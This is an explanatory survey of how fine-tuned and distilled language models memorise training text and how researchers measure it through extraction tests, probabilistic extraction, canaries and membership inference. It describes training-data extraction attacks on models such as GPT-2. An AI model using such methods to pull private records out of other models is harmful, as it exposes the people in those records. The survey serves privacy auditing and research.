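# Memorisation in fine-tuned and distilled language models: what extraction tests and internal evidence show

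## What it means for a model to memorise a particular text

A language model memorises a text when training leaves information about that text's particular wording in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes this from extraction, in which the model reproduces the stored text in its output. Fine-tuning a general model on hospital notes, legal files or company code can leave a particular document recoverable, and so can training a small model to imitate a large one. Researchers look for such documents with extraction tests, in which they prompt the model and compare its output with the training text, or by examining and altering the numbers the model computes while producing its output.

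### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

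Training uses the same probabilities. At each position in a training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The training procedure adjusts the weights to lower the average over the text's *n* tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

This is the cross-entropy loss. Its exponential, perplexity, is easier to interpret. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if there were ten equally likely tokens at every step.

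Suppose a clinic note reads: "Seen 14 March, left knee pain after a fall. Advised rest and ibuprofen. Ref 58203." The clinic drew the five digits at random, and each digit is one token. A model that wasn't trained on the number can, on average, do no better than give each correct digit a probability of 1 in 10, which means a perplexity of 10 on the number and a 1 in 100,000 chance of generating it. A model that gives each correct digit a probability of 0.95 has a perplexity of 1.05 on the number, and sampling produces the whole number 77% of the time. The two models differ much less on the words "rest and ibuprofen", because so many other notes contain them.

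### Fine-tuning and distillation

Developers first pretrain a model on a large general corpus. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, usually with the same loss. It may update every weight, or it may keep the original weights fixed and train a small add-on called an adapter. The common adapter method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large weight matrix and trains only the narrow ones. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and an adapter of rank 8, that means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

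Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical setup, in which the teacher is a fine-tuned model with 12 billion weights from the open Pythia family and the student has 1.4 billion weights. A third model, the baseline, is the same size as the student but trains directly on the data with cross-entropy, which shows what a small model would have stored without a teacher.

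In soft distillation the student learns from the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities. Write $v_i$ and $z_i$ for the raw scores that teacher and student give to token $i$. Dividing these scores by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities gives

$$q_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}, \qquad L_{\text{soft}} = T^2\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

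The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A temperature above 1 flattens both distributions, which gives the teacher's less likely options more weight in the loss. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, added the factor $T^2$ because the gradients from the soft targets otherwise shrink as the temperature rises.

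An example with a three-token vocabulary shows how this differs from ordinary training. Suppose that only 5, 8 and 2 can follow "Ref", and that 5 follows it in the note. The teacher's probabilities below come from a worked example in *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015), and the temperature of 2 is the one Borkar and colleagues use.

| | "5" | "8" | "2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot target (the note itself) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
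| Teacher, T = 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Teacher, T = 2 (soft target) | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Student, T = 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Student, T = 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The student's loss against the one-hot target is −log 0.60, or 0.51, and it keeps falling until the student puts all its probability on 5. The divergence from the soft target is 0.18, which the factor of 4 scales to 0.71, and it reaches zero when the student gives 5 the teacher's probability of 0.95. If the teacher had never stored the number and gave each digit a probability of one third, the one-hot target would still push the student towards 5, but the soft target would lower the student's probability for 5 from 0.60 to one third, even though the note is in the student's training data. Many recipes blend the two losses, which gives the student some direct pressure to learn the note whether or not its teacher has stored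 it.

Hard distillation drops the teacher's probabilities and trains the student on text that the teacher generated. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) describes the procedure for machine translation. A trained teacher translates every source sentence in the training set, and the student trains on those translations with ordinary cross-entropy. The targets are one-hot again, but they come from the teacher, so the student trains at full strength on whatever reference number the teacher writes, whether it is the real "Ref 58203" or a wrong one such as "Ref 41977".

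Soft targets can also transfer information that is missing from the student's own training data. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the handwritten digits on which they trained a student. After they corrected its general bias against answering "3", the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. But it had learned the general shape of a digit, and the wording of a particular document may not transfer as easily.

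### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of roughly a dozen to a hundred layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the vector at each position as a residual stream to which every layer adds. A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions. It scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and adds a weighted sum of their contents to the stream. The feedforward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each position separately and adds its own result. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into scores for the next token.

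The vector at a given layer and position is an internal state, also called a hidden state or activation. The model computes new states for every prompt, but its weights stay fixed once training ends, so anything it retains from the clinic note is in the weights. A state can contain information from the note only while the model is processing a prompt, and the digits in that state may have come from the weights or the prompt.

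### Three claims in one word

"The model memorised the note" can mean that some prompt makes the model output the note (the output claim), that training on the note made the model better at predicting it (the training claim), or that an identifiable state inside the model stores or produces the note (the internal claim). People often treat these claims as interchangeable, and the clinic note shows why that is a mistake.

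A model can reproduce part of the note exactly without having trained on it. It may well continue "left knee pain after a fall. Advised" with "rest and ibuprofen", since that is what clinicians write, and it would have no internal state specific to this note. It can even output the number if the prompt contains it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) told OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model, to repeat 3,000 training passages and 3,000 comparable passages from outside its training data, and it reproduced both at the same rate. The match may also come from a different training text, such as a referral letter that quotes the note. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted from a training set the passages that a model had completed word for word,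 then trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them because of near-duplicates, shorter overlapping fragments and simple patterns such as counting.

Training on a text can affect a model even when extraction fails. Suppose that fine-tuning on the note raises the probability of each correct digit in a five-digit number from 0.10 to 0.30, but a wrong digit has probability 0.35. Greedy decoding will get the number wrong every time. Sampling would produce it about once in 410 attempts, compared with once in 100,000 before, so a single greedy test misses a large effect. The change may also be too diffuse for anyone to identify a state that holds the number. Cooper and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to 50-token passages from books it had not trained on, and used them to set the threshold above which a passage counts as memorised.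 For some books the threshold was as low as $10^{-27}$, so a passage just above it would count as memorised even though sampling would practically never produce it.

The internal claim could hold on its own if someone pastes the note into the prompt of a model that never trained on it and asks for a summary without identifiers. The summary omits the number, but a probe, a simple classifier trained on internal states, may well still read 58203 from the states at those digits, because the model has just processed them. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list this as an open problem for interpretability in general: some of the structure researchers find in hidden states is only a surface pattern of the input.

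Biderman and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and colleagues (2024), who swapped internal states between models and concluded that verbatim memorisation depends on the model's general ability to predict language, not on specific weights alone. A model might therefore recite the clinic note because of fine-tuning even if researchers can't find a particular place inside the model where the note is stored.

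*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) claims that text which comes out of a model must have been in its parameters. Liu and colleagues are more cautious. They use "memorised" for a model that generates near-copies under suitable prompts, and say explicitly that they do not mean the model "contains" its training data. For a long random string that appears nowhere in the prompt, the stronger claim seems right insofar as the weights must encode the string somehow. But they need not encode it in one place, or in a form that anyone could read without running the model.

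### Sequences, facts and styles

Training on the clinic's files could teach a model three things. It could learn the note as a sequence and continue "Advised rest and ibuprofen. Ref" with 58203. It could learn a fact and state in different words that the patient who hurt a knee in March has reference 58203. Or it could learn the clinic's style and write new notes in the same clipped phrases, with five-digit references that belong to no patient.

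Rewording the prompt helps to tell these apart. A model that has learned a fact should still produce it when the question is paraphrased, whereas recall of a sequence often depends on the original lead-in. A learned style also appears in text about invented patients. Most facts also have no single source. Jurafsky and Martin mention that a model can learn who wrote *A Room of One's Own* from next-token prediction. Many texts contain that fact, so deleting one of them should change little. The reference number is hard to classify because it is both a random string and a fact about one person. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) puts such cases in a separate category, entity-level memorisation, in which the model links a person to a detail without repeating the original sentence. In the paper's example, a training text gives John Smith's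 phone number, and the model later includes that number in a made-up anecdote about calling him.

That link usually causes the privacy harm. A hospital that checks only for exact copies of its notes could approve a model that reveals reference numbers in new sentences. It could also wrongly flag a model that has only learned to write like a clinician.

Different copyright claims require different evidence of memorisation. A complaint about infringing output requires evidence that the model produces the text. An argument that the model is itself a copy depends on what training left in the weights, so *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) treats memorisation as a property of the model's probability distribution, regardless of what anyone has prompted it to produce. Cooper adds that neither kind of evidence settles whether the output could replace the original in the market.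 He wrote his note because prospective plaintiffs were asking him about a paper on extracting books from fine-tuned models, and he considers that paper's main measurements invalid.

The internal claim matters in practice to interpretability researchers because anyone who wants to delete one text from a model would like to know what to change. Biderman and colleagues report from the same experiments that more than half of the interventions that produced memorised tokens relied only on general language-modelling components. They see this as one reason why attempts to make models unlearn a text so often damage their other abilities.

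## How extraction tests work and what they count

The output claim is the easiest of the three to check, and most published memorisation rates come from one simple test of it.

### The standard test

The tester takes a text from the training data and splits its tokens into a prefix and a suffix, usually 50 tokens each. The tester then prompts the model with the prefix and uses greedy decoding to generate as many tokens as the suffix has. The text counts as memorised if every generated token matches the suffix, and the memorisation rate is the share of tested texts that are memorised.

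The test uses a definition from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain a *k*-token string *p* followed directly by *s*, and the model produces *s* when prompted with *p* under greedy decoding. In the paper's example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable if the model produces it when prompted with "My phone number is".

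Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, applied the test to fine-tuning. They trained StarCoder2, an open family of code models, on 20,000 Java files and cut the files into windows of 300 tokens. The last 50 tokens of each window were the suffix, and the prefix was the 100, 150, 200 or 250 tokens before it. They varied the prefix length because earlier studies had found that models reproduce more training text when given longer prefixes. Memorisation rates are therefore hard to compare unless the prefixes were equally long.

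The suffix has to be long enough that a model is unlikely to match it by predicting ordinary text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, chose 50 tokens after comparing a large training set with news articles written later. They found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations, and doubled that length to be safe. Length is only a proxy for how hard the text is to predict. The whole clinic note has fewer than 30 tokens, so the usual split doesn't fit it, but a five-token suffix would be enough for the reference number because its digits are random.

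The test also assumes that the model will continue the prompt. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* points out that this suits completion models better than chatbots, which reply in a conversational style. Given half a medical note, a clinic's fine-tuned chatbot might reply with a question about it. The test would then not count the note as extracted, even if the chatbot had memorised it.

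### Extraction without the training text

In the standard test, the tester already has the text, but an outsider usually doesn't. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) started without it in the first well-known attack on a large language model, described in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They attacked GPT-2, whose training set OpenAI had never released. They generated a large amount of text with three sampling strategies and ranked it with six measures, looking for passages to which GPT-2 assigned a much higher probability than a comparison model did. They took 100 candidates from each of the 18 combinations. More than 600 of the 1,800 candidates appeared word for word in the training data, which GPT-2's creators helped to confirm. In the best combination, 67 of 100 did.

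Carlini and colleagues defined a string as extractable if some prefix makes it the model's most likely continuation. This definition also covers prompts that tell the model to repeat a sentence. They found no simple way to exclude such prompts, so they kept their own prompts short.

Nasr and colleagues call a text *discoverably* memorised if the model, given its real prefix, produces its real suffix, and *extractably* memorised if someone without the training data can construct a prompt that produces it. To measure extractable memorisation, they prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each, and searched the training data for every 50-token run in the output. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output matched, with about 365,000 to 2.9 million distinct 50-token strings per model. Earlier attacks had seemed far less productive, mostly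 because researchers had to check candidates by hand and so missed most of the training text they had extracted.

These percentages are similar to the rates from the standard test, which Nasr and colleagues put at roughly 1% for many models, but they have a different denominator. The standard rate is the share of tested training texts that can be extracted, while the rate for unprompted extraction is the share of the model's output that is memorised. A model that wrote one memorised licence notice over and over would have a very high rate of unprompted extraction but reveal almost none of its training data.

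Someone auditing their own fine-tuned model has the fine-tuning data and can test every document in it directly. An outsider's attack shows what a stranger could extract, but the auditor needs the complete training data to score it properly, because the model may output any part of that data.

### Scoring an inexact copy

Under exact matching, a 50-token suffix with one misplaced space does not count as extracted. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case from *The Great Gatsby*. The probability of the exact text was below the paper's threshold, but versions that differed by little more than the spacing around a dash had a probability of 0.777. Researchers have several looser scores for such cases.

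The longest exact match is the length of the longest run of tokens that the output shares with the training text. It still works when the output starts a few words late or opens with a phrase that isn't in the training text. But a single wrong token in the middle of an otherwise correct 50-token suffix cuts the longest run to about 25, which is no longer than the overlaps Nasr and colleagues found between unrelated texts. They also had to filter out repeated spaces and lists of numbers, which produce long matches that aren't evidence of memorisation.

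An n-gram is a run of *n* words or tokens, and n-gram overlap measures how many of the output's n-grams also occur in the training text. The usual measure is BLEU, a machine-translation score that combines the overlap for several values of *n*. According to Satvaty and colleagues, one group counted a BLEU score above 0.75 as approximate memorisation, a threshold it chose by reading samples, and found up to twice as much memorisation as with exact matching. The score flagged some outputs that human judges did not consider memorised and missed some that they did, which is unsurprising because it largely ignores where in the text the n-grams occur. For example, it could give a high score to a new note that strings together the clinic's stock phrases and a low score to a close paraphrase of a real note.

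Near-verbatim matching counts how many edits separate the output from the true suffix. The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which the tokens differ, so one extra word at the start can make nearly every later position count as an error. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, so it counts that extra word as one or two edits. Cooper and colleagues accept up to five edits in 50 tokens.

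Any such allowance treats all tokens alike. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows a continuation of a Wikipedia article in which Pythia 12B placed a Japanese handball player at the 1984 Olympics instead of the 1988 Olympics. The output differs from the article in 10% of its tokens, so it would pass a test that allows five edits. A 50-token medical note would pass the same test with all five digits of its reference number wrong. For privacy, it makes more sense to score the number on its own and ignore the punctuation.

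### Probabilistic extraction

A looser comparison doesn't help if greedy decoding takes a wrong turn early and never comes back. Suppose a model gives 49 of the 50 suffix tokens a probability of 0.99 each. The remaining token has probability 0.45, and at that position a wrong token has 0.50. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token every time, so the text fails the standard test however often anyone repeats it. With sampling, the probability of the whole suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

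$$p = 0.99^{49}\times 0.45 \approx 0.275$$

More than one sample in four would therefore reproduce all 50 tokens exactly. The probability of seeing the suffix at least once in *n* independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

which comes to 62% for three samples, 80% for five and 96% for ten.

Hayes and colleagues found real cases of this. In one, Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first at every position of the suffix except the 37th, where it ranked it second. Greedy decoding therefore chose the wrong token there, while sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step (top-*k* sampling with *k* = 40) produced the entire suffix 16.2% of the time.

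The tester can calculate the probability that the model will produce the true suffix, instead of estimating it from samples. This takes one run of the model over the prefix and true suffix, after which the tester multiplies the probabilities of the correct tokens in the suffix. The tester can use the same run to calculate the result for any other split between prefix and suffix. Hayes and colleagues checked this method on 250 texts by drawing 1,000 samples for each, and the results agreed. If the tester doesn't have access to the model's token probabilities, they have to draw samples.

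On 10,000 training emails from the Enron corpus, Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% under greedy decoding, but 9.04% were extractable given enough samples (the probabilistic rate). For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The greedy rate can also rank models wrongly. It was higher for Pythia 1B than for GPT-Neo 1.3B, although the probabilistic rate was higher for GPT-Neo at every number of samples. The greedy rate is usually the lower of the two, but not always. If the tester requires a 99.9% chance that a text will appear, it takes about 169 samples per text for Pythia 2.8B's probabilistic rate to match its greedy rate.

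With enough samples, a model might produce a predictable text it never trained on, so the same researchers also ran the method on unseen emails from a spam collection. Even with very many samples and a required probability of only 10%, the model generated fewer than 1% of them, compared with more than 5% of the training emails. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because spam is quite different from office email.

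Researchers have to choose how high the probability must be. Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no standard, because a risk that is acceptable for a stock phrase may be unacceptable for a phone number. Cooper and colleagues use 0.001, which is strict for a 50-token sequence because the average (geometric mean) probability per token must be at least 0.87, and no more than three tokens can have a probability as low as 0.1.

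Combining the probabilistic approach with near-verbatim matching takes much more computation, because the tester needs the combined probability of all acceptable variants. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token suffix. Estimating a total of 0.001 reliably by sampling would take around 100,000 samples per text. Cooper and colleagues instead use beam search. Their program keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the finished ones within five edits of the true suffix. This sum is a lower bound on the true total, and computing it takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. For one *Gatsby* passage in Llama 1 13B, the exact suffix had a probability of 0.143 and the near-verbatim lower bound was 0.716.

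Results for OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data show what each choice adds. The probabilistic figures are lower bounds.

| Share of passages extracted | Greedy decoding | Probability of at least 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact suffix | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Within five edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

The same model can thus have a memorisation rate of 0.6% or 2.6% on the same passages. Rates for passages written after the model's training stayed close to zero throughout, so the extra matches are unlikely to be due to chance.

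Some memorised passages are too improbable for anyone to extract, so Cooper and colleagues propose a stricter definition of "extractably memorised" in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. The text's probability under the model must be higher than comparable unseen text reaches, and the model must be nearly certain to produce the text within a stated number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets both conditions in Llama 3.1 70B, while 68.5% meets the first. "Extractable" now has at least three technical meanings, so readers comparing papers have to check which one each paper uses.

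### The canary exposure score

If the tester can plant a text before training, there is a more sensitive option. A canary is a random string that an auditor inserts into the training data. After training, the auditor computes the model's probability for the canary and for alternatives of the same format that were never in the data, and ranks them all from most to least probable. For a canary of rank *r* among *N* candidates, including the canary itself,

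$$\text{canary exposure score} = \log_2 N - \log_2 r$$

If the clinic's reference number were a canary, there would be 100,000 candidates. It would score 16.6 if it ranked first and 13.6 if it ranked eighth, since every doubling of the rank lowers the score by one point. A number that the model had never seen would be as likely to rank in the top half as the bottom half, so its typical score would be about 1.

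The highest possible score depends on the number of candidates. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that take both images and text on canaries such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP. There are $2^{43}$ codes of this form, too many to score, so they ranked each canary against 19,999 random decoys. With 20,000 candidates, the maximum score is log₂ 20,000, or about 14.29. In their text experiments, they ranked four-digit codes against all 10,000 possibilities, where the maximum is about 13.29. A canary that ranks first gets the maximum in either case, so scores from candidate sets of different sizes aren't directly comparable. Ranking first among 20,000 sampled codes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because hundreds of millions of unscored codes could still be more probable than the canary.

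The score is useful mainly because it detects effects too small to show in the output. When Qwen3-1.7B had seen each canary eight times, the median score was about 4, or a rank of roughly 625 out of 10,000. That rank is much better than chance, but greedy decoding is very unlikely to produce a code that far down the list.

A canary that ranks first may still not be generated, as Schwarzschild and colleagues note. For example, if the planted two-digit code 58 has a probability of 0.30 and the ten codes that begin with 4 have 0.05 each, the planted code is by far the most probable. But if the other codes beginning with 5 add only 0.10, the first digit is 4 with probability 0.50 and 5 with probability 0.40, so greedy decoding starts with 4 and cannot produce 58. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore report rank and recovery separately. They also hide the code from the prompt when they test,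 since a model could otherwise copy it. They consider it uncertain how far results for canaries apply to real records.

### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a text and wants to know whether it was in the training set. Carlini and colleagues call this the least revealing kind of privacy attack. An attacker who uses it on the clinic note learns that the clinic trained on the note, but extracting the note would reveal the reference number.

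The simplest attacks treat an unusually low loss as a sign that the model was trained on the text. Stronger ones account for some texts being easy to predict anyway. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of texts, to run the Likelihood Ratio Attack. About half the models were therefore trained on any given text, and the researchers could check whether the target model's loss on that text was more like the losses of those models or of the rest.

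Hayes and colleagues then took the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be training data for a model with 140 million weights. Of these, 713 were training data and 287 were false positives, so the attack had found a real signal. But they could not extract any of the 713 with a meaningful probability. The easiest one to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

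Membership inference can succeed on a text that extraction fails to recover, because it picks up a relative change in probability, while extraction requires a high absolute probability. If training raises the probability of each token in a 50-token text from 0.05 to 0.06, the whole text becomes about 9,000 times as probable, which a good membership attack might detect. The chance of generating the text is still below $10^{-60}$.

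A text that passes a properly controlled extraction test must have been in the training data, at least as a near-duplicate, but Cooper and colleagues stress that failing the test is no evidence that a text was absent. When attackers can't search the training set, they often generate a lot of text and use membership inference to guess which parts are real training data, much as Carlini and colleagues did when they ranked GPT-2's output. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) compares several membership inference attacks used this way, because an attack's results on the usual benchmarks may not show how useful it is for extraction.

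### Access and typical errors

In the table, a false positive is a text that a score flags but the model did not memorise, and a false negative is a memorised text that the score misses. For membership inference, the terms refer instead to whether the text was in the training set.

| Score | Access it needs | Typical false positives | Typical false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact suffix match, greedy decoding | Prompting; the training text | Predictable text; text already in the prompt | One wrong token; a correct token ranked second; a chatbot that replies instead of continuing |
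| Longest exact match | Model output; the training text, or the whole training set if the prompt is unrelated | Quotations, boilerplate, lists of numbers | A copy with small changes spread through it |
| N-gram overlap (BLEU) | Model output; the training text | New text made of stock phrases | Paraphrases; a correct number in a new sentence |
| Near-verbatim match | Model output; the training text | Template text with the wrong name, date or number | Reordered or heavily edited copies |
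| Probabilistic extraction | Token probabilities, or many samples; the training text | Predictable text, if the threshold is too low | Text that needs a different prompt; slightly altered copies, if only the exact suffix counts |
| Canary exposure score | Control of the training data; token probabilities | Codes that the model can read or work out from the prompt | Codes that the model recalls only with a different prompt |
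| Membership inference | The text; usually token probabilities; for strong attacks, many reference models | Unseen text that resembles the training data | Training texts that barely changed the model, often ones it saw early on |

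## Repetition and predictable text as rival explanations

When a fine-tuned model completes one of the clinic's notes word for word, there are two explanations to rule out before concluding that it memorised the note from a single appearance in the clinic's files. The model may have trained on the note, or on something very like it, more often than anyone noticed. Or the note may be so predictable that the model could have completed it before fine-tuning.

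### Counting exposures

A text's exposure count depends on the number of exact copies, near copies and epochs, which are complete passes through the training data. If the clinic's files contain the note twice, plus a referral letter that quotes it, three epochs of fine-tuning expose the model to the note six times and to a near copy three times, for a total of nine exposures.

Deduplication programs easily miss near copies, which they usually look for by comparing short runs of tokens. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct five-token runs that both contain, divided by the number that at least one contains. A standard deduplication program removes texts with a similarity of 0.8 or more. A 50-token note has 46 such runs. Changing one token in the middle replaces five of them, so the two versions share 41 runs out of 51 and their similarity is 0.80. Changing two tokens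 that are far apart, as correcting two typos might, lowers the similarity to 36 out of 56, or 0.64, so the program keeps both versions.

The same number of repetitions can also have very different effects. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same web text, but added passages, biographies and test questions to the training data of one model in each pair. They chose at random how often each text appeared, from 0 to 256 times. For a model with 8 billion weights, loss on Wikipedia passages dropped clearly after 4 copies, but extraction detected a difference only at 16. The same number of copies had less effect when the training data was five times as large. Memorisation of texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while texts that appeared only in the last quarter were the easiest to extract. Fine-tuning datasets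 are small and come last, so each exposure probably has more effect. The canary experiments described later measure this effect.

### Near copies and the ninth copy

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested whether an extra copy of a passage can be detected when the training data already contains several. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text that included eight exact copies of a passage, and added a ninth for some of the models. An auditor then used the loss on the passage's suffix to tell which models had trained on the ninth copy. Over 85 passages, the auditor's advantage was 0.74, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The advantage is 2|AUC − 0.5|, where AUC is the chance that a model with the extra copy scores higher than a model without it, so 0.74 corresponds to an AUC of 0.87. When the eight copies had a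 different suffix from the passage, the advantage was 0.83, so the eight exact copies made the extra copy only slightly harder to detect.

In the same kind of comparison, the extra exposure lowered the loss by about 0.08 on each token of a 56-token suffix. That makes the whole suffix nearly 90 times as probable, though it may still be far too improbable to extract. The result shows that the effects of repeated exposure keep accumulating in language models. In image classifiers, by contrast, the researchers found that eight near copies made the original almost undetectable.

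A comparison that ignores near copies of a text attributes their effect to the text itself. The usual membership test compares models trained on a text with models trained on nothing like it. Liu, Liu and colleagues set up such a test for news articles, using fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B models and a threshold meant to flag only 1% of unseen articles. They then trained on near copies of 200 articles, such as versions syndicated to other outlets, but left out the articles themselves. The test flagged 99.7% of the absent articles as training data. For articles without near copies, the rate stayed at 1–2%.

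Deduplication didn't solve the problem. After the researchers removed near copies with a similarity of 0.8 or more and retrained, the test still flagged 92% of the absent articles whose closest remaining copy had a similarity between 0.5 and 0.7, although its threshold allowed for only 5%. Training both sets of models on the near copies and varying only the text in question does work. For the news articles, this reduced the AUC from 0.87 to 0.75, so the exact text still had an effect of its own. But this method requires the auditor to know about the near copies. With eight in the training data and a 5% threshold, an auditor who had accounted for only one wrongly flagged 70% of absent texts. Accounting for two reduced this to 19%, and accounting for four reduced it to 6%.

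The opposite mistake is to delete the note but leave its near copies in the training data, then retrain. If the new model still completes the note, as happened with some passages in the filtering experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, training may seem to have played no part.

Whether a paraphrase counts as an exposure depends on what the auditor wants to know. When Liu, Liu and colleagues replaced the near copies with paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the articles, the rate of false flags after a single exposure fell to 10%. Paraphrases had a much larger effect in a separate experiment with several epochs of fine-tuning. They also matter more for facts than for wording. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies and could still recover personal details. Given only a name, the larger model trained on paraphrases recovered these details more accurately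 than one trained on many exact duplicates. An auditor looking for the clinic's reference number should therefore count every document that links the number to the patient, whatever its wording.

### Three routes to a student

A distilled model can encounter a text in its own dataset, in its teacher's output, or only through the teacher's effect on other texts.

In the usual form of soft distillation, the student trains on the clinic note itself, with the teacher's probabilities as targets. It trains on the note as many times as a baseline that uses the same files for the same number of epochs. If the student reproduces the note, it may have memorised it from its own training data, and only a comparison with the baseline can show whether the teacher contributed anything.

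In hard distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote, so an auditor needs to search that text. Suppose a developer gives the teacher 200 prompts that resemble the start of the note, and the teacher includes the real reference number in 2% of its replies. The student's training text should then contain the number about four times, even if it includes none of the clinic's files. An auditor who searches only those files will miss these copies.

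The student may also train on neither the note nor any output that contains it. It could then learn the note's number only from the teacher's predictions on other texts, which is difficult when the number is random. Suppose the student learns the teacher's probabilities on 20,000 other notes with random five-digit references. The teacher may lean towards 5 as the first digit in many of them. But the student sees what the teacher predicts after "5" only in the 2,000 or so notes whose number starts with 5, and what it predicts after "5820" in only about two. The student could pick up the preference for the first digit, but probably not the whole number. Ordinary wording is easier to transfer because it follows patterns that many texts share.

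The student may have trained on a public text before distillation started, because teacher and student often come from the same model family and have the same pretraining data, as Pythia models do.

### Text that a model can complete unseen

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues give examples of text that their model could still complete after they removed training text sharing even a five-token run with it. The model continued the alphabet from J, a list of dates in December and a list of US presidents with their terms of office. A model can do this without having memorised a particular document. The same problem affects text that was in the training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) looked for training documents that the open model OLMo-2-1B could complete, and many of those it found were software licences and other boilerplate.

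In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) examined texts that seem to show memorisation after very few exposures. They sampled texts that Pythia 6.9B could reproduce for at least 32 tokens. Of these, 94% occurred at least once in every five million training examples. The researchers sorted the other 6% by hand.

| Type | Share | Why the model can complete it | Example |
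|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The format is standard and the prompt usually supplies the details | Program code whose names follow from a name in the prompt |
| Variant | 21% | The text also occurs with different spacing, punctuation or wording | A psalm with verse numbers |
| Inductive pattern | 17% | The text counts or repeats | Rows of rising numbers |
| Composition | 8% | The prompt shows how to combine common phrases | Medical abbreviations followed by their full names |

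Repetition explains the variants, since the model saw the text many times in forms that an exact search misses. The other three types are mostly predictable text. For some of these texts, a version of the model saved before the text appeared in training could already produce it, or something very close to it.

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) instead sorts memorised texts into those with many duplicates, those that follow a repeating or counting template, and a third group that the model appears to recall after few exposures. Much of the natural language in the third group is legal or liturgical text, which one would expect to occur often. The paper tested whether the same strings were common in the data but split into different tokens, and found no support for this. The test doesn't rule out the variants that Huang and colleagues describe, because a verse with different punctuation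 is a different string.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, trained small image-recognition networks to sort texts into these categories, using the scores that a language model's attention gives to earlier tokens. The networks often misclassified the few-exposure texts. They did much better with a simpler division into texts the model didn't reproduce, texts it could largely guess from the prefix, and texts it recalled. Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorisation after a few exposures may be an illusion. This goes further than their evidence, because they looked only at attention, and a model could also store a rare text in its feedforward layers. But their results suggest that auditors should report guessable texts separately.

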